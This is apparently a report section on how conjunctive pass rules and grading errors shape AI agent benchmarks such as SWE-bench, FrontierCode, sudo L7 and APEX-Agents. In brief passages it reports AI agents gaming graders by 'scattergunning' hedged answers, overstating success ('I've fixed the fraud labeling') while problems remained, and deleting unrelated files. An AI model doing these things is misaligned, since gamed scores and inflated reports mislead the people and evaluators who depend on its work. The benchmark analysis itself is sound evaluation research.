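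In the theory, this sensitivity is called information, and it equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the verdict. For a single gate with pass rate p, that is p(1 − p). Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that information is highest at a pass rate of 50% and half as high at about 15% and 85%. The number of attempts needed to separate two similar models is inversely proportional to the information.

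For two equally difficult gates that are independent for a model of given ability, the joint pass rate is p² and the information is 4p²(1 − p)/(1 + p):

| Pass rate at each gate | Joint pass rate | Information from one gate | From the joint verdict | From both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 9% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 49% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
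| 90% | 81% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The joint verdict on two gates is most informative when models pass each gate about 62% of the time. A single gate is most informative at 50%, so adding the second shifts the test's best range towards more capable models. When models pass each gate 90% of the time, the joint verdict keeps nearly all the information in the two separate verdicts. At 10%, it keeps less than a fifth, and an evaluator would need 2.75 times as many attempts as with one gate to separate models equally well.

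Treating an added pass criterion as added difficulty is a reasonable simplification. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that difficulty estimated from pass and fail results may reflect how strict the grading is as well as how hard the task is.

Dong and colleagues tested what a stricter criterion does on real runs, using ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimisation problems. Every run has a contest score, so they could apply different pass marks to the same runs. They compared the score of the median human contestant with that of the contest winner:

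| | Pass mark at median human | Pass mark at contest winner |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that a test can distinguish among the ten best later models | 1 | 2 |
| Later models with zero on every task | 0% | 73% |
| Earlier models with zero on every task | 9% | 89% |
| Agreement with human contest ratings, later models | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The "later" models date from 2026 and the "earlier" ones from 2025 or before. The stricter pass mark separated the best models, which the looser one could not, but it ranked the later models as a whole less accurately. Dong and colleagues conclude that each pass mark separates models within one range of ability, and that raising the mark moves that range without widening it.

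Changing the difficulty can also change how large a lead looks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat the gap between two models as an average of their gaps at each level of difficulty. If two models do equally well on easy tasks but differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy tasks would show them nearly tied. They proved that changing the mix of difficulties can alter the overall gap by at most L × W, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty and W is the average distance the tasks' difficulties must move to produce the new mix. If L is 0.5 and a stricter rule moves the tasks by an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can change by at most 10 points, so a model with a larger lead would stay ahead.

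This argument puts every task and every gate on one scale. In the Rasch model, the more capable AI model has the higher pass rate at every gate, so it can't be better at one gate and worse at another. If real models rank differently between gates by more than chance would explain, the gates are probably measuring different abilities.

### The floor effect

When a rule is so strict that almost every attempt fails, the few successes contain too little information to rank the models. Ndzomga's comparison of ways to shorten eight agent benchmarks shows how much this can cost. Each method chose a subset of tasks, and the study measured how well the ranking on the subset matched the ranking on the whole benchmark:

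| Tasks chosen | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pass rates between 30% and 70% | 0.910 |
| Easiest tasks | 0.894 |
| Random sample | 0.816 |
| Hardest tasks | 0.638 |

The hardest tasks did much worse than a random sample of the same size. The easiest subset did well largely because these benchmarks have few easy tasks, so it often included the same mid-range tasks as the first method. The comparison tested task difficulty, not added gates, but a gate that pushes pass rates towards zero should have a similar effect.

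Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks in *Messier* and found that requiring every check to pass can give a success rate near zero even when many of the checks pass. One of the benchmarks, HarveyAI-Lab, applies this rule to 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each. If the checks were independent, an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would pass all 60 on about two of the 1,000 tasks. An agent that passed each check 91% of the time would do so on three or four, so one run of the benchmark couldn't reliably distinguish the two agents.

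Current models can score near zero on part of a benchmark and well above that on the rest. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents on 250 software security tasks. The strongest agent's predicted pass rate was below half on 66 of the tasks. The top four agents, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had overlapping ability estimates. A stricter pass rule might help separate these four on the easier tasks while making the 66 hardest even less informative.

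### Stargazer's models on Hard tasks

Liu and colleagues publish both joint pass rates and pass rates at each gate. The per-gate rates cover only attempts with at least one submission, while the joint rates cover all attempts.

| Hard tasks | Residual gate | Count gate | Match gate | All four gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 59.5% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.7% | 58.2% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
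| GPT-5.3-codex | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 71.2% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 96.6% | 10.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64.2% | 35.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| o3-mini | 62.3% | 27.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The joint rates span less than 6 percentage points, compared with 49 at the count gate. Out of 120 attempts per model, GPT-5.2 met the joint rule seven times, Gemini-3.1-Pro six times, GPT-5.3-codex five times, and the other five models seven times in total. One more success would have tied Gemini-3.1-Pro with GPT-5.2 for first place.

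An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than D, finds a difference at the 5% level in only two of the 28 pairs, both with o3-mini as the weaker model. Chance alone could easily produce one or two such results. The count gate does much better, separating both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro from each of five other models by more than two standard errors, or ten pairs in total. These calculations treat the three runs of each task as independent, so the true numbers of separated pairs may be lower.

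The count gate spreads the models further apart, but it is a less valid measure of astronomy skill because an agent can guess the number of planets. Kimi-K2.5 comes third at this gate although it passed only one attempt overall.

The joint rule has a larger effect on the order of the models. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 is second at the residual gate and last at the count gate, and under the joint rule it ties with Kimi-K2.5 for sixth place. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model fits well within a chosen hypothesis but gets the number of planets wrong. If so, moving it down makes the ranking more valid, since a benchmark of planet finding shouldn't place it second. But its 10.3% at the count gate may represent only three correct counts in 29 submissions. The 95% interval for that result is about 4% to 26%, which includes the next lowest score, GPT-5-mini's 25.6%.

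The designers expect the joint rule to separate models more finely because the match and count gates catch different failures. That is a good reason to publish the two rates separately. A joint verdict records only that an attempt failed, so it can't distinguish a model that miscounts planets from one that gets their orbits wrong.

### A hidden gate for submitting in time

On Easy tasks the joint rates are far from zero and range from 13.3% to 80.0%, so the floor effect isn't a problem. But much of this spread has little to do with the four gates. For five of the eight models, only one set of whole numbers fits both the published joint rates and the rates at each gate:

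| Easy tasks, 60 attempts per model | With a submission | Pass the match gate | Pass all four | Joint pass rate | Joint rate among submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55 | 46 | 46 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 48 | 44 | 43 | 71.7% | 89.6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 25 | 24 | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 20 | 16 | 16 | 26.7% | 80.0% |

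The five models' joint rates differ by up to 50 points over all attempts, but by less than 10 points among attempts with a submission. GPT-5-mini leads Qwen-3.5-Plus by 6.3 standard errors over all attempts and by about 0.4 among those with a submission, so submitting in time is in effect a fifth pass criterion.

This gate can completely determine a comparison, as it does for Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini-3.1-Pro has 19 more attempts with a submission than GPT-5.2, 19 more passes at each of the four gates, and 19 more joint passes. Its lead, counted over all 60 attempts, is therefore the same on every published metric.

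The five models passed the match gate 172 times in total and all four gates 170 times, so the other three gates changed the verdict on only two attempts. On these tasks, the joint rule is almost the same as the match gate plus the requirement to submit, and it can't separate the models noticeably better than the match gate scored over all attempts.

Comparing only the attempts with a submission isn't entirely fair either. A model may run out of budget on the hardest tasks, which would inflate its pass rate on the rest. Someone who needs an agent to work within a budget may also reasonably count a missing answer as a failure. In that case, the benchmark should report the submission rate alongside the four gates, so that readers can tell whether a model ran out of budget or got the astronomy wrong.

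Liu and colleagues added written advice to some prompts, and the results give some evidence of the difference. With this advice, Gemini-3.1-Pro's pass rate on Easy tasks rose from 71.7% to 100%. In 12 of its 17 failures without the advice, the model submitted nothing. The advice covered both analysis and timing, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed.

The most striking reversal is on the Medium tasks. Among attempts with a submission, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 has the highest pass rate of all eight models at each of the four gates, but it ranks seventh on the joint rule, with 22.5%. Part of the reason is that it made a submission in only 76 of 120 attempts, compared with 111 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which ranks first on the joint rule with 35.0%.

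Liu and colleagues also publish the share of attempts that finished before the budget ran out, but this is a poor measure of the hidden gate. For five models, the share on Easy tasks is identical to the joint pass rate, probably because an attempt ends as soon as it passes. Unfinished attempts would then include those in which the model was still revising a wrong answer, as well as those in which it never submitted one. A later table appears to repeat nearly the same figures but labels them the share of attempts with at least one submission. If that label were right, every Easy attempt in which GPT-5-mini submitted an answer would have passed, but only 83.6% of them passed the match gate.

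### What results for each attempt would settle

Missing submissions explain only part of Claude-Sonnet-4.6's low rank on Medium tasks. Its percentages correspond to 35 passes at the match gate but only 27 joint passes, so eight attempts passed the match gate and failed another. All 76 attempts with a submission passed the BIC gate and only one failed the residual gate, so at least seven of the eight must have had the wrong number of planets. Such attempts can't pass the match gate under the printed formula, so either the program doesn't follow that formula or the two tables cover different attempts.

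Other entries support the second explanation. On Hard tasks, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-3.5-Plus have joint passes despite match rates of zero, and Gemini-3.1-Pro has about twice as many joint passes as its match rate allows. On Easy tasks, GPT-5.3-codex has a joint rate of 80.0% over all attempts but a match rate of only 78.9% among submissions. o3-mini's percentages would require at least 120 attempts with a submission, which is twice as many attempts as Liu and colleagues ran.

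The reported changes between prompts with and without the written advice imply different match rates for the same models on Hard tasks without advice: 40.0% for GPT-5.3-codex, 5.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 2.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and roughly 2.5% for GPT-5-mini. All four are compatible with the published joint rates, so the main table of gates probably covers a different set of runs. This also makes the exact counts for Easy tasks less certain, even though they are consistent with each other.

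Ndzomga recommends that every benchmark publish a single file with one row for each agent and task. For a joint rule, a more useful file would have one row per attempt, showing whether the agent submitted anything and which criteria its best submission passed. Krsteski and colleagues keep the verdict on each criterion in their collection wherever it is available.

With that file, anyone could use the same attempts to calculate how well the joint rule, each gate and the average of the gates separate each pair of Stargazer models. Resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, would account for the similarity between repeated attempts and show whether any difference between the rules was larger than the noise. The file would also show whether any submission passed the match gate with the wrong number of planets.

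## How is the rule used for software and professional work?

Benchmarks of programming and office work also require agents to pass several checks at once. Such work rarely has a single correct answer, so the checks are either tests or written criteria that an expert considers essential to the job.

### Two sets of tests

SWE-bench set the convention for coding agents. Its tasks come from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug or missing feature that human developers have already addressed. The developers' change came with tests, which fall into two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the code before the change and pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass both times. An agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes with its patch.

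Suppose a function that reads dates rejects 29 February 2028, which is a valid date. A fail-to-pass test checks that the function accepts this date after the agent's work. An agent that changes nothing fails this test, although it passes every test that passed before. Another agent might make the function treat every year as a leap year. The fail-to-pass test would then pass, but the function would also accept 29 February 2027, so an older test that expects an error for that date would fail.

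Neither set of tests catches a fault that no test covers, such as the same bug in a second function, so high scores can overstate how useful the patches are. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 98.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page. OpenAI, which released the benchmark in August 2024, retired it in February 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

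### Code that must be correct and secure

Working code can still let an attacker in, so some benchmarks also require code to pass security tests. *DualGauge* (2025) runs functional and security tests on each program. For each problem, it collects n programs and counts those that pass all the functional tests (c), all the security tests (s) and both sets (sp). The single-attempt pass rates are c/n for the functional tests, s/n for the security tests and sp/n for both. The benchmark averages each rate over all the problems.

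The same counts give the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. Replacing c with s or sp gives the figures for security and for both gates together.

The same program has to pass both the functional and security gates. Suppose an agent writes one program that works but is insecure and another that is secure but doesn't work. Over two attempts, its functional and security rates are both 100%, but its joint rate is 0%. *MACGen* (2026) therefore counts a success only when at least one of the k programs passes both gates. It uses this measure on two existing benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench. In CWEval, a program is secure if it doesn't trigger a known type of weakness in the security tests. A program that does nothing could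 often pass those tests, but it would fail the functional gate.

*SEEK* (2026) also reports how often working programs are secure. It calculates this share for each problem and then averages, counting a problem with no working program as zero. An invented example with two problems shows how it relates to the joint rate:

| | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
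| Problem B | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Average | 55% | 30% | 75% |

Multiplying 55% by 75% gives 41%, well above the true joint rate of 30%, because the agent's working programs are safest on the problem it rarely solves. Someone who plans to use the code without testing it needs the joint rate, but the last column is more useful to someone who already has a working program.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

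Projects also turn down secure, working code that is hard to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that human maintainers wouldn't accept. The paper's benchmark, from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's patch into the project. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

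The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Missing a blocker sets the score to zero, so blockers are gates in the sense used here. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses "gate" for a milder device that only caps the score. Blockers can cover whether the code works, the size of the change, its effect on speed and the quality of the agent's own tests. One type of check reverses SWE-bench's fail-to-pass idea by running the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

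In one task, the agent must send all warnings in a C++ project through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The printed output is the same either way, but if someone later changed where the function writes, the warning would be split between two places. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch scored zero.

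A patch that passes every blocker scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The benchmark score is therefore the joint pass rate multiplied by the average quality of passing patches. An agent that passes 50% of the time with an average quality of 0.90 scores 45.0%, slightly below one that passes 47% of the time with an average quality of 0.97. Cognition publishes the pass rate separately, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows only the combined score.

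In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. These figures imply scores of roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, so only part of the benchmark showed a floor effect.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that was told about a bug in one place also fixes it in a similar place nearby. The scores of eight models spread out considerably:

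| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Cognition says that the new version separates models more clearly, but the larger number of gates probably isn't the main reason. If the scores were plain pass rates and the extra gates were independent and as hard as the old ones, each score would be raised to the power 1.43. Claude Opus 5.5 would then fall to about 42% and Kimi K3 to about 31%, a gap of 11 points, compared with 10.4 originally. The actual gap is 27.8 points, so either the new gates or the tasks themselves are much harder for the weaker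 models. We can't separate these two causes because the reference solutions also grew, and now change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code.

### Judging the whole attempt

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) judges the agent's patch, what the agent checked and what it told the user. The name refers to level 7, the grade of a staff engineer, who often has to deal with vague requests and risks that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI published the benchmark, which has 60 tasks written by engineers at that level or above. Thirty-eight use private production code from three companies. The requests are as brief as real ones, such as "Make this faster", and the right response may be a warning or a plan instead of code.

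Each task has a hidden rubric, with 1,287 criteria across the benchmark. The task's author assigns severities:

| Severity | Meaning | Criteria | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | the point of the task | 69 | yes |
| Critical | missing it sinks the work | 305 | yes |
| Major | missing it may sink the work | 632 | no |
| Minor | worth getting right but rarely decisive | 191 | no |
| Extra credit | goes beyond the request | 90 | no |

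An attempt must pass all of its task's crux and critical criteria, which average about six per task. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the attempt, runs the code and marks every criterion as pass, partial or fail. A partial on a crux or critical criterion counts as a fail. The grader uses test results as evidence, whereas in SWE-bench they decide the outcome.

The grader never sees the severities, which a program applies afterwards. Anyone with the stored verdicts can therefore try a different pass rule without grading the attempts again. Hiding the severities also prevents the grader from becoming stricter or more lenient through knowing that one verdict will decide the attempt.

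Of the 374 gates, 203 (54%) don't test whether the code works. The rubrics label each criterion with one or more of eight kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Criteria | Gates | Share that are gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 391 | 171 | 44% |
| Engineering craft | 271 | 53 | 20% |
| Verification | 255 | 58 | 23% |
| Questioning assumptions and raising risks | 182 | 51 | 28% |
| Communication | 160 | 35 | 22% |
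| Practical judgement | 106 | 14 | 13% |
| Persistence | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| Truthful reporting | 90 | 66 | 73% |

Truthful reporting has the fewest criteria but by far the largest share of gates, and 48 of the 60 tasks have at least one. An agent that falsely claims to have run a check will usually fail, however good its code is.

A gate can allow more than one way to pass. Heiner and colleagues give an invented example about webhooks, which are automatic messages from one company's software to another's. A user asks the agent to confirm receipt even when processing has failed, so that partners stop resending the same message. The criterion accepts either a design that saves the failed message or a warning that the message could be lost for good. This puts an either-or criterion inside a rule that requires every criterion to pass, and it lets the agent do what the user asked as long as the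 user knows the risk.

### Three ways to fail with working code

In one sudo L7 task, a user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers. The correction takes one line, but applying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers. The rubric covers whether the agent notices this risk and says so before anyone applies the change.

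In another task, involving an app for charitable giving, a user asks whether donors could split a donation between several organisations. The app already had this feature, and Claude Opus 5.5 came across the relevant code, but it still built a new interface and database structure. All 267 of its tests passed, but the company was left with two systems for the same job. The rubric rewards an agent that points to the existing feature and asks what the user needs. Without such tasks, an agent could do well on the benchmark by raising an alarm about everything or by always building more.

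The third task asks the agent to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it couldn't repair without the real data. A compensatory rule might have reversed their ranking. Heiner et al. defend the strict rule by comparing the agent to a colleague whose one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of a report.

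### How well sudo L7 separates models

Nineteen models each made three attempts at every task. The leaderboard of 13 November 2026 falls into three groups:

| Group | Model | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | 52.2% |
| Top | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% |
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.1% |
| Middle | GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.9% |
| Middle | Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.2% |
| Middle | GPT-6 Astra | 31.1% |
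| Bottom | The other 13 models | 9.4% to 18.9% |

If each model's pass rate were the same at every gate and the gates were independent, the leader's 52.2% would correspond to a pass rate of about 90% per gate, and the lowest score to about 68%. The joint rule would thus widen a 22-point gap at each gate to 43 points. The true per-gate rates are probably lower for both models, because failures tend to cluster on the hardest tasks.

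The leaderboard doesn't give results for each task, so Heiner and colleagues calculated two margins of error for the difference between a pair of models, each 1.96 times the standard error of that difference. The optimistic margin treats a model's 180 attempts as independent. The conservative margin counts only the 60 tasks, as if the three attempts at each always ended the same way. Of the 171 pairs of models, 78 differ by more than the conservative margin. None of the 84 pairs within a group does, so the order of the top three models could be due to chance.

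On Stargazer's Hard tasks, only two of 28 pairs of models differed at the 5% level. Stargazer and sudo L7 both use a conjunctive rule, so the rule can't explain the contrast between them. sudo L7 has more attempts per model, and its pass rates are further from zero. Its designers also started each task from a failure by a leading model and used trial runs to check whether agents' performance varied, so some of the separation comes from how they chose the tasks. The project hasn't published pass rates for the individual gates, so outsiders can't check whether the joint rule separates the models better than requiring only working code would.

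### When every criterion is a must-have

In APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor released in January 2026, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The 480 tasks are set in 33 simulated projects, each with about 166 files and with tools such as mail, chat and spreadsheets. Experts wrote the rubrics, which have one to ten criteria each. In one task, the agent must give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from one file and earnings from another.

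Vidgen and colleagues report the average share of criteria met and Pass@1, the joint pass rate for a single run. They also run each task eight times and report Pass@8, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once, and Pass^8, the share it solves every time.

| | Criteria met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
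| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.1% | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 30.3% | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.5% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

The joint rule ranks the models in the same order as the average share of criteria met, apart from a tie at 18.4%. Under the joint rule, the best model's Pass@1 is six times the worst model's, compared with 3.4 times for criteria met, but the gap in points is smaller, at 20 rather than 28. Of the 28 pairs of models, 20 differ significantly under the joint rule after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study doesn't test the same pairs on criteria met, so it can't show which measure separates them better.

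The must-have rule does little to detect side effects. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although no task required it. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests would catch comparable damage to existing code. The APEX-Agents rubrics describe what the output must contain, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass unless a criterion covered the deletion.

The benchmarks also treat unfinished attempts differently. APEX-Agents fails any run that exceeds 250 steps, and 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs exceeded that limit. sudo L7 discards and reruns any attempt that reaches its five-hour limit, so finishing in time is less of an unstated pass criterion there than in Stargazer.

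### Requiring success every time

Pass^k applies a conjunctive rule to repeated attempts instead of criteria. If an agent passes a task on c of n runs, the chance that k runs drawn from them are all passes is

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent passes six of eight runs, Pass^2, which requires both of two runs to succeed, is 15/28, or 54%. Pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, and Pass^8 is zero. Pass@2, which requires only one success in two runs, is 96%. Pass@k suits someone who can check the results and keep the best one, while Pass^k suits someone who has to rely on every run.

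A typical APEX-Agents task has about four criteria, and Pass^8 requires the agent to meet all of them in each of eight runs, which takes about 32 favourable verdicts. If all the tasks were equally hard for Gemini 3 Flash, its Pass@1 of 24.0% would imply a Pass^8 of about 0.001%. Its actual Pass^8 was 13.4%, because some tasks were much harder for it than others. The model never solved 63.3% of the tasks, and it solved the remaining 23.3% on some runs, with an average pass rate of about 45%.

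Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same Pass@1, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 42 of the 480 tasks in all eight attempts and Gemini 3 Pro about 31. Pass^8 should reveal this kind of difference, although here it is only about 1.3 standard errors. Dividing Pass^8 by Pass@8 suggests that agents differ widely in consistency, although Vidgen and colleagues conclude from the nearly stable rankings that the differences are small. Gemini 3 Flash solved 37% of the tasks it solved at least once in all eight attempts, compared with 17% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

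### A loophole in the must-have rule

In July 2026, Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The criteria checked whether the correct information was present, so an answer that gave a ratio as "14.2 or 15.1" met a criterion that required 14.2. Adding more criteria of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because hedged answers would have met those too.

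*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour "scattergunning". The new version of the benchmark gives hedged answers zero on the criterion concerned and warns agents about this in advance. It has 80 tasks in each of the three professions, with clearer information about which answer is right. Some older models still had penalties of more than 20% on Pass@1, while most newer ones had none. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in September, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its runs.

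By late November the leaders were:

| | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | ±4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | ±4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.1% | ±4.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 78.0% | ±4.8 |
| Hy4 | 77.6% | ±4.5 |

Only the first and fifth models differ by more than their combined margins. The best score in January was 24.0%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the clearer tasks raised scores overall, according to Bennett and colleagues.

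Mercor's pages give different metrics for the ranking. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* calls the average share of criteria met the primary metric, while Bennett and colleagues rank by Pass@1. The scores above are probably Pass@1, because Mercor's newsletter page lists the same 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon as a Pass@1 score.

### Who decides what is essential

The benchmarks differ in what can fail an attempt and in who makes that decision:

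| | What an attempt must pass | Who decides | What can't fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | every test in both sets | the project's developers, through the tests they wrote | anything the tests don't cover |
| FrontierCode | every blocker | the project's maintainer, with reviewers | style and readability, if marked as non-blockers |
| sudo L7 | every crux and critical criterion | the task's author, with a reviewer | major and minor criteria |
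| APEX-Agents | every criterion | professionals in the field | anything left out of the rubric |

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to protect their own code, not to define success for an agent. The rule treats every test as essential, although nobody had to decide that each one was. In FrontierCode and sudo L7, someone decides whether each criterion is essential. The APEX-Agents experts decided this earlier, when they chose what to put in the rubric. To check their choices, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch. They found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or task details in 10% of those tasks, and the team then fixed such problems across the benchmark.

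In DAYJOB: Tax, a set of 50 tax assignments on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page, an attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points. If a rubric had 40 equally weighted criteria, an attempt could miss any two and still pass, even if one of them was the amount of tax owed. This threshold is strict, as the best model passes only 10.8% of its attempts. But because points on some criteria can make up for missing others, the rule can accept a return with a serious mistake and reject one with three trivial ones.

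Agents may also have to guess which requirements are essential. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the prompt states both gates. The agent must write a new version of a program that compares networks, and this version must match the original's results and run at least 5,000 times as fast, using the geometric mean over the test cases. In sudo L7, the gates are hidden from the agent, and nobody answers its questions during an attempt. Hiding a gate is reasonable when it checks for a hazard that any experienced engineer would look for. It is harder to defend when the gate reflects one maintainer's preference, as it may in the C++ warning task, where another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small change later.

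Agreement between experts about which criteria are essential would be useful evidence. The human study for sudo L7 compared verdicts on whether attempts met the criteria, and model graders matched an engineer's verdicts about as often as a second engineer did. The engineers didn't independently assign the severities in that study. Since the verdicts are stored separately, Surge AI could have a second engineer assign severities and then recalculate the leaderboard without running new attempts.

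## How do grading errors add up when every gate must be passed?

Graders make mistakes. A test may require a function name that the task never mentioned, or a model grader may miss a warning in an agent's report. When every gate must be passed, one false fail is enough to reject an attempt that deserved to pass, while a bad attempt is accepted only if it gets a false pass on every gate it should have failed.

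### Two error formulas

Suppose an attempt deserves to pass all m gates, and the grader wrongly fails it at each gate with probability b. If the errors are independent, all m verdicts are right with probability (1 − b)^m, so

chance of rejecting a good attempt = 1 − (1 − b)^m

| Gates | 1% false fails per gate | 5% per gate | 10% per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
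| 6.2 | 6% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |

Tasks in sudo L7 have 6.2 gates on average. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of gates, it would reject about 27% of good attempts, or slightly fewer if some tasks have many more gates than others. To reject only 5% of good attempts, it could wrongly fail no more than about 0.8% of gates.

Now take a bad attempt that deserves to fail d of the m gates. If the grader misses each of these failures with probability a, then

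chance of accepting a bad attempt = a^d × (1 − b)^(m − d)

With 6.2 gates and both error rates at 5%, the rule accepts 3.8% of attempts that should fail one gate and 0.2% of those that should fail two.

False fails limit how high an agent can score. In this example, an agent that did every task perfectly would score only 73%. If false passes are rare, the gap between two weaker agents also shrinks to about 73% of its true size.

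False passes matter most when good attempts are rare. Suppose only 5% of attempts are good, and every bad one should fail exactly one gate. Correct passes and false passes would each make up about 3.6% of all attempts, so about half of all passes would be false. If every bad attempt should fail two gates, only about one pass in twenty would be false.

### Errors that occur together

Grading errors at different gates are often related, because one grader reads the same transcript for every gate. If errors fail 5% of good attempts at each of 6.2 gates, the total share of good attempts rejected can range from 5%, if the errors all fall on the same attempts, to 31%, if no attempt has more than one.

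For example, a broken test environment might cause 4% of attempts to fail every gate, while in the remaining attempts the grader wrongly fails 1% of gates, each independently. The error rate per gate is still about 5%, but the rule rejects 10% of good attempts instead of 27%. In sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues discard and rerun attempts that end in an infrastructure error, which removes one source of shared errors.

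The same clustering makes false passes more common. Suppose 4% of bad attempts come with a report so persuasive that the grader passes them on every gate, and the grader misses 1% of failures in the rest. An attempt that should fail two gates then has about a 4% chance of passing both, compared with about 0.25% if the errors occurred independently at the same overall rate.

Errors can also persist from one run to the next. If 5% of the gates always reject good work and the others never do, a perfect agent still scores about 73%, but it fails the same tasks every time. It therefore passes all three runs on about 73% of tasks, compared with only 39% if the errors are random. On a benchmark that rewards consistency, random grading errors can make a consistent agent look inconsistent.

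### The sudo L7 grader study

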